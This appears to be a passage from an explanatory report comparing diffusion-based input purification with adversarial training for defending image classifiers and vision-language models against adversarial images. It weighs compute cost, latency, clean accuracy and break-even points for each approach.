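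At 100 steps, the classifier in the same comparison could be about 200 times as slow as the current leader. The trend cannot be reliably extrapolated to a network that large, which would also take a great deal of compute to train.

The adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the RobustBench table has about the same clean accuracy as DiffPure and is 24 points more robust than one-step DiffPure. Its forward pass takes about 0.009 seconds, less than a sixth of the time for one-step purification. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that faces only l-infinity attacks, purification has no advantage at any inference budget tested. The adversarially trained classifier remains weak against other attacks even when scaled up, so a defender worried about those may still prefer the purifier.

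### Models too large to retrain

Purification compares more favourably with adversarial training when the protected model is a large vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using ADBM to clean the model's input images, since adversarial training would require an extremely large amount of computation.

With ten attack steps, adversarial training uses about 11 times as much computation per example as ordinary training. Developers who are already near the limit of their budget usually can't afford this. Many people who deploy these models also have no access to the weights or the training data. A purifier requires neither, and the same one can be used with several models or kept when a model is updated. Adversarial training has to be repeated for each new version.

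Suppose one forward pass of the large model takes 100 times as long as a pass of WideResNet-70-16. One round of adversarial training on 50 million existing images would then take as long as 60 billion denoiser evaluations. If purification took as long as it does on CIFAR-10, the break-even point would be 600 million queries with 100 steps and 60 billion with one. At a million images a day, reaching those totals would take about 20 months and 164 years. Larger images would make each purification slower, so both break-even points would come sooner.

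The delay also matters less when the model itself is slow. If an answer takes two seconds, a one-step latent purifier that needs 0.1 seconds for a 512×512 image adds 5% to the wait. The 45-second loop that Lin and colleagues timed would still be too slow for a conversation.

Losing clean accuracy matters more for these models than for CIFAR-10 classifiers, because people ask them about small print, charts and screenshots. In Lin and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy dropped severely on photographs containing text when the purifier shrank the image first. Protection on the web-shop pages also weakened sharply when the attacker knew about the purifier.

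A third option, for a developer with access to the weights, is to adversarially train only the image encoder. The encoder is often much smaller than the language model, and AdvXL's results with ViT-g suggest that training at this scale is feasible. The new encoder would still have to work with the existing language model and, like other adversarially trained models, would probably be vulnerable to attacks outside its training.
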